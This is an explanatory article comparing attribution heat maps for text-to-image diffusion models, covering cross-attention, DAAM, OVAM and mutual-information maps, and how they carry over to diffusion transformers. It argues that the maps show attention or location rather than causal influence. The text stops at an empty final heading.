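# Attribution maps for text-to-image diffusion models: cross-attention, DAAM and mutual information compared

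## Text-to-image diffusion models and what attribution asks of them

An attribution map for a text-to-image model is a heat map over a generated picture that gives each location a score for one word of the prompt. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced one such method with the prompt "monkey with hat walking". They gave it to Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator whose weights the company Stability AI had made public, and printed three heat maps beside the result, for "monkey", "hat" and "walking". Suppose the map for "hat" is bright over the hat. One reading is that the word put the hat there. But the bright region may also mean only that the method has located the hat, as an object detector could, or that the network drew on the word while working on that patch, whether or not anything came of it. Telling these readings apart takes some knowledge of how the picture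 came about. (Tracing a generated image back to the training pictures behind it is a different problem that shares the name "attribution".)

### From noise to picture

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Its training consists of adding noise to real images and learning to predict that noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that many later systems build on. Take a training picture x and a grid ε of random numbers of the same size, and mix them:

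xₜ = aₜ·x + bₜ·ε, where aₜ² + bₜ² = 1

The index t is the noise level, from 1 to 1,000. At level 1 the mixture is almost all picture. With the schedule Ho and colleagues chose, the picture's weight a falls to about 0.28 by level 500, where the noise's weight is 0.96, and to below 0.01 by level 1,000, where nothing recognisable remains. In each round of training, the network, called the denoiser, receives a noisy picture and its noise level and predicts ε. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

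Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture, since subtracting either from the noisy image leaves the other. At high noise levels the prediction is vague, because many pictures could have produced the same noisy image and training on squared error pushes the network towards their average. A caption narrows the range of likely pictures, which is how its words affect the generated image.

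Generation reverses this process, starting from random numbers. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a portion of it, adds a little fresh noise and moves down to the next noise level. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Later solvers take larger steps, and Tang and colleagues generated their images in 30.

The repetition complicates attribution because the word "hat" is an input to every step. Each step also works on the result of the earlier ones, so a small early difference can grow into a different composition. Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even minor perturbations produced significantly different images, which was one of their reasons for reading the network's attention instead of altering its input and watching the output.

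### The latent grid

Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. It follows the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which first trains a pair of networks to compress and restore images. The encoder turns a picture into a latent, which is a much smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns a latent back into a picture. The decoder runs once, at the end of generation.

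For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion's denoiser works on a 64 by 64 latent grid, where each cell stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A heat map taken from the denoiser is initially no finer than this grid, and any smooth outline in the published version comes from enlarging it. The raw data is often coarser still, because the layers that bring text into the model work at grid sizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes. On the 8 by 8 grid, each cell covers 64 by 64 pixels, which might be the monkey's whole head.

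### How the prompt reaches the picture

Before denoising starts, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words, parts of words and formatting markers) and outputs one vector for each. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "bed" in "hospital bed" also contains some information about "hospital". Strictly speaking, a map labelled "bed" is a map for the vector at that position in the prompt.

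Most systems then amplify the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without the condition by blanking it out at random during training. At generation time the denoiser makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines them:

guided prediction = without + s × (with − without)

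At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged. Tang and colleagues kept the default of 7.5. If the two predictions for some number in the latent are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well above both. Guidance this strong makes the images less varied. The difference in the brackets shows, cell by cell, what the whole prompt contributes to the prediction at that step. Guidance therefore already includes a crude deletion test, which removes every word at once. Maps of mutual information, a measure of how much the text reduces uncertainty about the image, start from the same kind of difference.

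How the token vectors affect the latent depends on the design of the denoiser, and two designs matter here. The U-Net, which Stable Diffusion used through its 2.x versions, shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Convolutions, which combine neighbouring cells, handle local detail, and separate cross-attention layers bring in the text. In a cross-attention layer, each image location assigns the prompt's tokens weights that add up to one and receives information from the tokens in those proportions. The weights that all locations give to one token make up that token's cross-attention map. Information flows only from the text to the image, so the text encoder's vectors stay the same in every layer.

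The diffusion transformer removes that separation. Stable Diffusion 3 (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*) cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2 cells and treats each patch as an image token, so a 64 by 64 latent becomes 1,024 tokens. The image tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and every token can attend to every other. *EDiT* (2025) splits this joint attention into four blocks: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. Only the image-to-text block resembles a cross-attention map. Because text tokens also attend to image tokens, the vector at "hat" changes from layer to layer and gradually accumulates information about the image.

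Stable Diffusion 3 also differs in its training target. It mixes picture and noise along a straight line, (1 − t)·x + t·ε, with t now running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the difference ε − x. Simple arithmetic recovers the noise from that difference and the noisy latent, so it is still fair to call the network a denoiser.

Some diffusion transformers keep separate cross-attention layers for the prompt, but joint attention is now the usual design. *TIDE* (2026) reports that most current leading models use it, and lists FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 as generators built on diffusion transformers. The best-known attribution maps come from the older U-Net design. Tang and colleagues built DAAM, which sums cross-attention maps, on Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the mutual-information maps of 2023 used version 2.1. Researchers have to check case by case whether a finding about either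 kind of map carries over to a joint-attention model.

### Three questions for one heat map

People use a heat map for the word "hat" to answer at least three questions: where the hat is in the image, where the network attends to the token "hat", and how the image would change if the word were removed from the prompt. Each question needs different evidence. We can answer the first by having a person outline the hat, and the second by reading the network's attention weights. The third requires a second run from the same starting noise, with the word removed and everything else held fixed.

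In *What the DAAM*, Tang and colleagues ask which parts of an image each word influences most, compute their answer from attention weights, and test it against annotators' hand-drawn outlines of objects. This is reasonable as long as influence, attention and location all pick out the same parts of the image, as they may well do in a picture of a monkey with a hat.

The two questions have different answers in an example from *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). For the prompt "a woman in a hospital bed", the bed is plainly visible and easy to locate, and the attention map for "bed" highlights it. Yet when Kong and colleagues ran a photograph of such a scene back to its noise in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and regenerated it from a prompt without the word "bed", the omission had no effect. They explain that a woman in a hospital is presumably in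 a bed anyway, so the word adds almost nothing to the rest of the prompt.

Here, a good heat map for "bed" should cover the bed if it is meant to show where the bed is, but should be close to blank if it is meant to show what would change without the word. No single map can do both, so calling a map accurate means little without specifying which it is meant to show.

The word "bed" may contribute to the image even if deleting it changes little. Deletion measures what a word adds *given the others*, and in this prompt "hospital" may be enough to produce a bed. Deleting both words might well remove the bed, even though deleting either one alone would have little visible effect. An attention map may therefore show where the network got its information, which deleting one word at a time would miss. But the heat map would look the same if the network read from "bed" wherever something bed-like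 appears, with no effect on the output.

The location question is hard to answer for the many words that don't describe something with a clear outline. For the prompt "people running", Tang and colleagues ask whether "running" covers only the knees and feet or the swinging arms as well. The phrase "at night" is even harder to locate because it names no object, yet removing it would presumably change the lighting of the whole scene.

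The gap between attention and effect also appears outside the U-Net. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3, the amount of attention a token receives does not reliably predict whether the image needs that token to match its prompt.

### Overlap, plausibility and faithfulness

The standard score for location is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. Suppose an object occupies 100 cells and a map marks 150, 80 of them on the object. Together they cover 100 + 150 − 80 = 170 cells, so the IoU is 80/170, or about 0.47. Marking cells outside the object lowers the score, as does missing cells on it. A map that marked only 60 cells, all on the object, would score 60/100, or 0.60, which is higher than the larger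 map's score even though it misses more of the object. Marking the entire 64 by 64 grid would include every object cell but score only 100/4,096, or about 0.02. Because a heat map holds graded scores, computing IoU requires choosing a threshold above which a cell counts as marked. The mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over many examples.

A high IoU shows that a map marks the right location, but it doesn't settle the other two questions. In the hospital picture, a map that traced the bed perfectly would have an IoU of 1, even though removing the word from the prompt changes nothing.

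In research on explaining language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output). An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, since a person who could already tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need it. The same objection applies to human labels, because they encode what people think the model *should* have relied on.

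Hand-drawn object outlines are labels of that kind, so on this view IoU measures plausibility. So do the ratings that Tang and colleagues collected from crowdworkers, who judged how well each highlighted region reflected its word. Tang and colleagues also use the term, concluding from the ratings that their maps are plausible. But they describe the outline test and the ratings together as proof that the method is correct, which seems too strong for a method meant to show influence. The outline test does show that attention weights hold some spatial information about words, since they would hardly line up with objects otherwise. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026), which still uses DAAM as its baseline, more modestly treats attention maps as a useful signal for inspection and not as true object outlines.

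An attention map accurately records attention weights, but it can mislead a reader who takes it as a record of influence. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter, which can be tested. One test, called erasure, involves deleting the input that the map ranks highest to see whether the output changes, or deleting the input it ranks lowest to see whether the output stays the same. For an image generator, this means a prompt intervention, in which a word is removed or replaced while everything else is held fixed.

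Erasure can also miss things, as the hospital bed suggests, and there is no direct measure of faithfulness to check it against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validation an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be faithful everywhere, and proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. An attention map could therefore reflect the influence of "hat" fairly well in one prompt but that of "bed" poorly in another.

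## Cross-attention maps and how DAAM adds them up

Stable Diffusion produces cross-attention maps as a by-product of generating an image. Each time its U-Net brings text into the image, it computes a weight for each pair of image location and token, uses the weights once and discards them. DAAM, the method behind the monkey's three heat maps, saves these weights and adds them up. Whether the total shows a token's influence depends on how each layer uses the weights.

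### One cross-attention layer

A cross-attention layer takes in a feature vector for each image location, which describes the noisy image around it, and a vector for each token from the text encoder. The layer multiplies these vectors by matrices learned in training. One matrix turns a location's features into a *query*, and two others turn a token's vector into a *key* and a *value*. The layer uses the query and key only to compute how well the location and token match, and the location receives the value.

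To score a match, the layer multiplies the query and the key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries. The softmax function then turns a location's scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values as the rows of K and V, the whole layer comes to two lines:

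M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = MV

Suppose a prompt has three tokens: "cat", "hat" and the end token that marks where the text stops. Their scores at one location are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The location receives 0.67 times the value for "cat", plus 0.24 times the value for "hat" and 0.09 times the value for the end token. The layer uses this mixture to update the location's features.

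Each row of M holds one location's weights, and each column, laid out as a grid, is one token's cross-attention map. Stable Diffusion 1 pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so M has 256 rows and 77 columns in a layer that works on a 16 by 16 grid.

A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads. Over 30 denoising steps, they produce 3,840 maps for each token, at several grid sizes. Getting a single attention map for "hat" therefore requires choosing how to combine them.

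### Prompt-to-Prompt: changing the maps to change the picture

Researchers first used these maps for editing. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, worked with Imagen, a Google text-to-image model. They faced the same sensitivity to small prompt changes that Tang and colleagues later encountered. If a user generates a "lemon cake" and then asks for another kind of cake from the same starting noise, the composition changes completely. In the maps for a picture of a bear and a bird, they saw that the bear's pixels gave high weight to the word "bear" and that the layout was already visible in early steps.

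Their method generates the old and the new picture side by side from the same noise. At each step it replaces the maps in the new run with the maps M from the run with the old prompt, while the values V still come from the new prompt. The new cake then keeps the structure of the old one. For bigger changes, Hertz and colleagues replaced the maps only during the early steps, because replacing them throughout can keep the picture from matching the new prompt. When they swapped "bicycle" for "car" and kept the old maps to the end, the picture still showed a bicycle. They could also multiply the map of a single token by a number between −2 and 2, which made a "fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy.

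Hertz and colleagues altered the maps and the picture changed accordingly, which is better evidence that the maps help determine layout than a heat map lying over the right object. The same experiment shows how much also depends on the values, since identical maps with new values gave a different cake. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise describes the map as linking a token to a region and the value as carrying the meaning.

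Hertz and colleagues kept every head's map separate when editing, and averaged the maps only for their illustrations. Their result therefore supports the claim that the complete set of maps steers the image, but it doesn't automatically extend to a sum of the maps, because the individual maps can't be recovered from the sum.

### DAAM step by step

Tang and colleagues wanted a single map per word for the whole generation, which Hertz and colleagues had not built. They considered gradients, which measure how much each output pixel would change with a tiny change in the input. But this requires a backward pass through the network for every pixel and across all the steps, and a 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels. Attention weights need no backward pass, because the model already computes them as it generates the image. They also lie between 0 and 1, and earlier work had linked them to word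 attribution in language models.

During an ordinary generation run, DAAM records M from every head of every cross-attention layer at every step, including both the downsampling and upsampling layers. It then takes the chosen word's column from each M and reshapes it into a grid.

These grids have different sizes, so DAAM enlarges each one to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which calculates every new pixel as a smooth blend of the 16 nearest cells. DAAM then adds the enlarged maps together. Writing F̃ for an enlarged map and k for the word, the score at pixel (x, y) is

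D(k, x, y) = Σ F̃(i, t, h, k, x, y)

where the sum runs over all layers i, steps t and heads h. Every map has the same say. A map from the first step, when the latent is nearly pure noise, counts as much as one from the last, and an 8 by 8 map counts as much per pixel as a 64 by 64 one.

D is the soft heat map that people usually see laid over a picture. To turn it into a region that can be scored against an outline, DAAM sets the threshold relative to the word's own peak:

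mask(k, x, y) = 1 if D(k, x, y) ≥ τ × (the largest value of D for word k), otherwise 0

The fraction τ lies between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and got the best overlap with hand-drawn outlines at about 0.4. At that setting, a pixel belongs to the word's region if its score is at least 40% of the word's highest score in the image.

### What the sum leaves out

DAAM adds up the attention weights M and ignores the value vectors V. In the earlier example, "cat" had a weight of 0.67 at one location and "hat" had a weight of 0.24. If the value vector for "cat" has length 0.1 and the one for "hat" has length 2, then "cat" contributes a vector of length 0.067 and "hat" contributes one of length 0.48. The contribution from "hat" is about seven times as large, but an attention map still shows "cat" as the dominant word there.

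Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues made this argument for language models in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They wrote the output of attention as a sum of transformed vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, and measured the length of each product instead of the weight alone. In BERT, a Google language model, the marker that separates two passages receives very large weights. But its transformed vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little to the output.

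Ordinary words in BERT showed almost no such relation (−0.06), and within a head the lengths typically varied by only about 22% around their average. A twentyfold gap like the one between "cat" and "hat" would be extreme there. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT and a translation system, so the size of the effect in an image generator would have to be measured separately. But in any attention layer, the weight is only one of two factors, so it doesn't determine their product on its own.

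In a U-Net, keys and values depend only on the text encoder's vectors, which stay fixed during generation, so within one head the value vector for "hat" is the same at every location and every step. Correcting DAAM for that vector's length would make the head's whole map brighter or dimmer without changing its shape, but it would change how much each head counts in the sum. If one head gives "hat" its highest weights over the hat but has a very short value vector for the word, and another gives it its highest weights over the background and has a long one, DAAM still counts the two heads equally. The resulting map appears to show the hat with some spill around it, even though most of what the word contributed went to the background. Even a corrected sum would be incomplete, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel.

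The weights are also relative, because they must add up to one across the tokens. If "hat" is removed from the three-token prompt and the other scores stay at 2 and 0, the weight for "cat" rises from 0.67 to 0.88, even though the location matches "cat" no better than before. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Even at a location that matches none of the words, the weights still add up to one, so some tokens must receive weight. According to *Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (2026), the prompt's own tokens receive between 77% and 80% of each location's weight in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger U-Net model. The rest goes to the end token and the padding after it, which act as attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

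Thresholding then removes most of the information in the weights about how much attention each word received. Suppose the map for one word peaks at 0.6 and the map for another at 0.06, after dividing each sum by the number of maps. With τ at 0.4, the cut-offs are 0.24 and 0.024. If the maps have the same shape, the two words get identical regions, although one received ten times the attention. Soft heat maps have the same problem when the colour scale is set separately for each word. Tang and colleagues scale their word-pair comparison this way and say so in a caption, which notes that the map for a comma is weak in absolute terms. The scaling is harmless for their purpose, which was to show where each word's attention falls, but it is misleading if a reader assumes that two equally bright maps mean two words mattered equally.

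A cross-attention map records where text information enters the U-Net, but that information can also affect other parts of the image. Tang and colleagues justify enlarging the maps by pointing out that the U-Net is convolutional, so a cell in an inner layer corresponds to a patch of the final image. This is only roughly right, because Stable Diffusion's U-Net also has self-attention layers, in which image locations exchange information across the whole grid. Information that enters at the monkey's head in one layer can affect the sky two layers later.

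Tang and colleagues concede part of this in their limitations section. They cite a 2019 paper by Serrano and Smith, which found that gradient-based rankings of attention weights often predict a model's behaviour better than the size of the weights. They argue that attention is still the most feasible option because gradients require too much computation here. That's a fair reason to use the method, but it has no bearing on whether the maps show influence.

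### Maps for words that are not in the prompt

DAAM can only draw a map for a word in the prompt. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, removed this restriction. Their method, OVAM, generates the picture as usual but saves the queries from every head and step. The user then writes a second text, the attribution prompt, which plays no part in generating the picture. The text encoder and the network's own key matrices turn it into new keys K′, and OVAM computes

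M′ = softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d)

with the saved queries. From there it continues like DAAM, except that it enlarges the maps by bilinear interpolation, a simpler blend of the four nearest cells. If the attribution prompt is identical to the original one, the keys are too, and the result is the same as adding up the original maps. For "monkey with hat walking", Marcos-Manchón and colleagues entered "mouth" as the attribution prompt and got a map that highlights the monkey's mouth.

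The map shows which parts of the picture have features that match the key for "mouth", so it can locate the mouth well. It also suggests that the denoiser represents mouths in a way that its key matrices can pick out, even when the prompt doesn't mention them. But the map can't show the word's influence on the picture, because "mouth" wasn't in the prompt and no layer had a value vector for it.

Such a map also doesn't show that the object is in the picture. The softmax runs over whatever tokens the attribution prompt contains, and thresholding by the map's own maximum always marks at least one pixel. Searching for "submarine" in the monkey picture would therefore also produce a region. One would have to look at the unscaled values or the picture itself to distinguish that region from a correct match.

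A map can fit an object closely even if the word it was made for played no role in generating the object. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested OVAM on images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from photo captions. Its masks matched hand-drawn outlines about equally well whether the caption included the object's name (mean IoU 58.3%) or not (58.4%). When the name was missing, the caption often had a synonym or implied the object, so another word had probably caused it to appear. A close fit in an ordinary DAAM map is therefore not evidence that a word in the prompt caused the object to appear.

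Marcos-Manchón and colleagues then used gradient descent to find the token vector whose map best fits a hand-drawn outline of an object, instead of searching for the best word. This required one annotated image per object class and less than a minute on a single graphics processor, and the resulting tokens worked on new images. Each class had one token for the object and one for the background. The background token was initialized from the marker that opens every prompt, which tends to collect attention from the background. The optimized tokens correspond to no words, so their maps can segment images using the generator's features but don't show how language influences the picture.

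It is easy to confuse location with influence when applying these maps. In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025) used OVAM to look for social bias. They generated pictures from prompts that name a profession, computed one map for the profession and another for a gender or race that the prompt didn't mention, and measured how much the two regions overlap. They read a large overlap as a sign that the model has entangled the two concepts, arguing that both influence the same pixels during generation. But the word for the gender or race can't literally have influenced those pixels, because it wasn't in the prompt.

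Another, more ordinary explanation for the overlap is that a picture of a doctor shows a person, and the features that match "doctor" and "woman" will both tend to lie on that person. So even a model that shows women and men equally often should produce some overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues' thresholding makes the overlap harder to interpret, because it keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels, which gives both words regions of the same size however weak the match. In the second half of their work, they steer generation by pushing the latent at each step towards less overlap. There the unmentioned word does affect the picture, but only because they built it into the sampling procedure.

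### Choosing heads

In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that different heads do different things, which weakens the case for adding them all up. They listed 34 visual concepts, such as animals, materials and geometric patterns, with ten example words for each, and generated 2,100 varied images with Stable Diffusion 1, using 50 steps per image. At every step and for every head, they picked one word per concept and compared the keys of these 34 words with the queries from the image, much as OVAM does. They then added one to that head's count for the concept with the highest average weight across the image.

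Each head thus produced 105,000 votes. Counting votes avoids the problem that scores have different scales in different heads. A concept's *head relevance vector* lists how many votes the concept got from each of the 128 heads, rescaled to a fixed total.

To test whether the vectors mean anything, Park and colleagues multiplied heads' maps for the words of the prompt by −2 throughout generation. They altered more and more heads, starting with either the most or the least relevant to a concept. In a picture of a copper object, the look of copper was gone once they had altered the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant, it lasted until they had altered 71. This is evidence about what the heads do, which a heat map alone can't provide. The intervention is rough, though, because multiplying by −2 reverses and doubles a head's contribution instead of switching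 it off. The test shows that these heads can remove the look of copper, but it is weaker evidence of what the picture would look like with them switched off.

In April 2026 the same group applied the vectors to attribution in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026). They wrote DAAM as an average over all heads and steps, which differs from the sum only by a constant factor and gives the same masks. They then averaged over just the 30 heads most relevant to the concept in question. In one example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both a rodent and a computer mouse for the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk". The DAAM map for "mouse" covers both. With the 30 heads most relevant to animals, the map covers only the rodent, and with the 30 most relevant to electronics, it covers only the computer mouse.

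The example suggests that the sum mixes separate meanings of one word, and that selecting heads can separate them. Selecting heads also makes the map depend on the analyst, who has to name a concept before seeing where the word's attention falls. The wider evidence so far is thin, since it comes from 100 images of ten kinds of animal, all with the prompt "photo of a" followed by the animal's name, and the reference outlines came from another model instead of a person. Selected heads fit those outlines slightly better than DAAM did (mean IoU of 0.777 versus 0.754 at τ = 0.4), but Park and colleagues chose to use 30 heads based on the same animal benchmark, and at that threshold both 20 and 40 heads did worse than DAAM. I would want to see the gain hold up on other concepts before preferring selected heads in general.

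### Keeping the steps apart

DAAM sums attention over all steps, so its maps don't show when a word's attention settled on a region. Hertz and colleagues had already noticed that the early steps fix the composition, so a map that weights 30 steps equally may consist mostly of attention from after that point. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, from July 2026, still adds up heads and layers but keeps the steps separate, producing a sequence of 30 maps for each word instead of one. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 60 prompts that follow set patterns (such as an object alone, an object with an adjective, or an object on a background) and the same 16 random starts for each prompt.

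Two kinds of number summarise a sequence. The first is entropy, which measures how spread out a map is. After rescaling the map so that its values p add up to one, it is

H = −Σ p log p

One measure of how attention changes during generation is entropy, which is higher when attention is more spread out. Attention spread evenly over all 4,096 cells of a 64 by 64 grid has an entropy of 8.3 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 4.6 when it is spread evenly over 100 cells. The other measure is the distance between the maps of two successive steps, which is large when attention moves. For the prompt "a bird on a branch", attention starts out broad and shifts a good deal, then moves less and less, with only small refinements in the last steps. The tool built on these measures divides the process into four named phases, though the number four is a design choice rather than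 a finding.

Separate maps can show, for example, that a word's attention jumps from one object to another halfway through, which a sum would show as two faint regions. They still omit the values, and rescaling each map to add up to one again removes information about how much attention the word received. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* presents the maps as summaries of attention, not as proof of cause, and leaves open whether the same phases appear in SDXL or in diffusion transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

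### What it takes to compute the maps

All these methods need access to the network's internals. The code that Tang and colleagues published attaches to a copy of Stable Diffusion or SDXL on the user's own machine and records the attention weights while the model generates a picture. It doesn't work with online services that return only finished images.

If the attention weights are accessible, DAAM adds almost no computation, because the network calculates them anyway. DAAM only has to save, enlarge and add them, and one run yields maps for every word in the prompt. OVAM must also save the queries, but it can then map a new word with a pass through the text encoder and a new softmax, without generating the image again. Head relevance vectors require a large set of images at the start, but they can be reused for later images from the same model. Removing words one at a time requires another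 generation per word, but unlike the attention methods, it also works on a closed model if the service lets the user fix the starting noise.

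## Maps from diffusion transformers

DAAM relies on the U-Net's separate cross-attention layers, which joint-attention models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 lack. Getting a DAAM-style map from these models requires extracting it from a larger attention matrix and making several choices that the U-Net's design had fixed.

### One softmax for text and image

Because joint attention treats text and image tokens as one sequence, its scores fall into four blocks, depending on which kind of token supplies the query and which supplies the key:

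| | Text keys | Image keys |
|---|---|---|
| **Text queries** | text to text | text to image |
| **Image queries** | image to text | image to image |

For a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, so the image-to-text block makes up about 7% of the matrix. These counts come from Shin, Hwang and colleagues' *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025). They label the blocks by the direction in which information flows, so their "T2I" block is the image-to-text block here.

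*What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) describes the image-to-text block as equivalent to U-Net cross-attention. It does pair image queries with text keys in the same way, but its weights behave differently because the softmax runs along the whole row. Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, write out the weight that image token i gives to text token j. With s for the scores, it is

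wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (Σ exp(sᵢₖ) over text tokens + Σ exp(sᵢₖ) over image tokens)

A U-Net has only the first sum, over the text tokens. In the earlier prompt, the exponentials for "cat", "hat" and the end token at one location were 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the exponentials for the image tokens add up to 32, these weights fall to 0.17, 0.06 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.74 goes to the image tokens. At a second location with the same text scores, where the exponentials for the image tokens add up to 100, "cat" gets only 0.07. The raw map for "cat" is therefore more than twice as bright at the first location, although both locations match the word equally well.

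Lv and colleagues point out that FLUX.1 has eight image tokens for every text token at this image size, and argue that this dilutes the prompt. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports that image tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 give text far more attention than its small share of the sequence. These can both be true, because text can get more than its share and still get much less than the 100% it gets in cross-attention. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the split for Qwen-Image on 553 short prompts. Text received about 24% of the image tokens' attention, most of which went to formatting tokens, and the prompt's own words received less than 5%.

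### Carrying DAAM over

The image-to-text block is the natural choice for attribution because its weights determine how much of each text token's value enters the image. The text-to-image block determines what information the text tokens receive from the image, which affects the picture only through later layers. The image-to-text maps also fit objects better. Shin and colleagues found this in most layers of FLUX.1, and *Seg4Diff* shows text-to-image maps that cover only part of an object.

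Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between image locations. In a text-to-image row, the weights for all image locations must add up to one, so the attention for a large object's word is spread thinly. This alone would not harm a DAAM mask, whose threshold is relative to the peak, but the competition also exaggerates differences within the object. Suppose two patches of a cat have scores of 6 and 4. In a text-to-image row, the second patch gets 14% of the first one's weight and falls below DAAM's 40% cut-off. In the image-to-text block, each patch has its own row. If the other exponentials in each row add up to 20, the weights are 0.95 and 0.73, and both patches pass. The image-to-text block has this advantage only where the word takes up much of a patch's attention, and the figures for Qwen-Image suggest that this is not usually the case.

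One can use the raw weights, which compare the word with everything a location attends to, or divide each weight by the location's total attention to text, which compares the word only with the other text tokens. Dividing restores the weight of 0.67 for "cat" at both locations in the example. It also makes the map bright at locations with almost no attention to the prompt, as long as most of that attention goes to "cat".

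*Seg4Diff* tested a different rescaling, which stretches each word's map to run from 0 to 1. On one set of photographs, this lowered the mean IoU from 61.8% to 57.0%. The method assigns each pixel to the word with the highest value there, so stretching removes real differences in strength between words. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also stretches the maps, but then adjusts each one using the model's denoising error when the prompt is only that object's name, because small, partly hidden or rare objects otherwise tend to lose pixels to others. This correction is sensible for finding objects, but it makes the map a worse record of attention, since the network may really have given the small object's name little weight.

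Finding the word's column takes some care because each word appears at least twice in Stable Diffusion 3's sequence, which contains tokens from two kinds of text encoder, CLIP and T5. T5 also splits "panda" into three tokens. Shin and colleagues combined the maps from both encoders and noticed that T5's attention for "blue sky" sometimes spread to the sea. *Seg4Diff* switched T5 off to save memory.

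### Which layers to add up

All the layers use the same grid, 64 by 64 for a 1,024-pixel image, so there are no 8 by 8 maps to enlarge. But many layers give noisy maps, and Shin and colleagues found more noise in larger models. They compared each layer's maps for 100 prompts with masks from a segmentation model and kept the five layers that matched best, which for Stable Diffusion 3 were numbers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 of 24. *Seg4Diff* uses layer 9 alone. *RefAM* (Kukleva, Simsar and colleagues, 2025) could leave out the first 60% of layers in the video generator Mochi and locate objects no less accurately.

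Selecting a few layers also saves time. DAAM can get its weights from a U-Net with little extra computation, but modern attention routines are fast partly because they never store the full attention matrix. Shin and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3 takes 7.1 seconds per image with such a routine and 20.5 seconds without it. Their editing method ran at nearly normal speed when only five layers were computed without the fast routine.

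If a layer was chosen because its maps fit objects, that fit is not evidence that the words influence the image there. *Seg4Diff* has better evidence for layer 9, from an intervention. It blurs one layer's image-to-text weights along the text tokens, so that each word's weight spreads to its neighbours in the prompt, and generates the image again. Blurring layer 9 produced images that no longer matched the prompt, whereas blurring other layers mostly caused minor damage. Layer 9's value vectors for text are also unusually long compared with those for the image, which fits the argument of Kobayashi and colleagues that a weight's effect depends on the value it multiplies. The blur affects all the words at once, though, so it shows that the layer matters but doesn't confirm the map for any particular word.

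Li and colleagues found a case in which a head's attention to the prompt's words was a poor guide to its effect on the image. They ran Qwen-Image on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run. The apple turned into a banana after they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads, starting with those that attended least to the prompt's words, but it did not when they started with those that attended most. Heads with high weights on the word contribute most to a DAAM-style sum, but here they were not the ones that determined which object appeared. The experiment used a single denoising step of a sped-up model, so the proportions may differ in a normal run.

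### Text tokens that change

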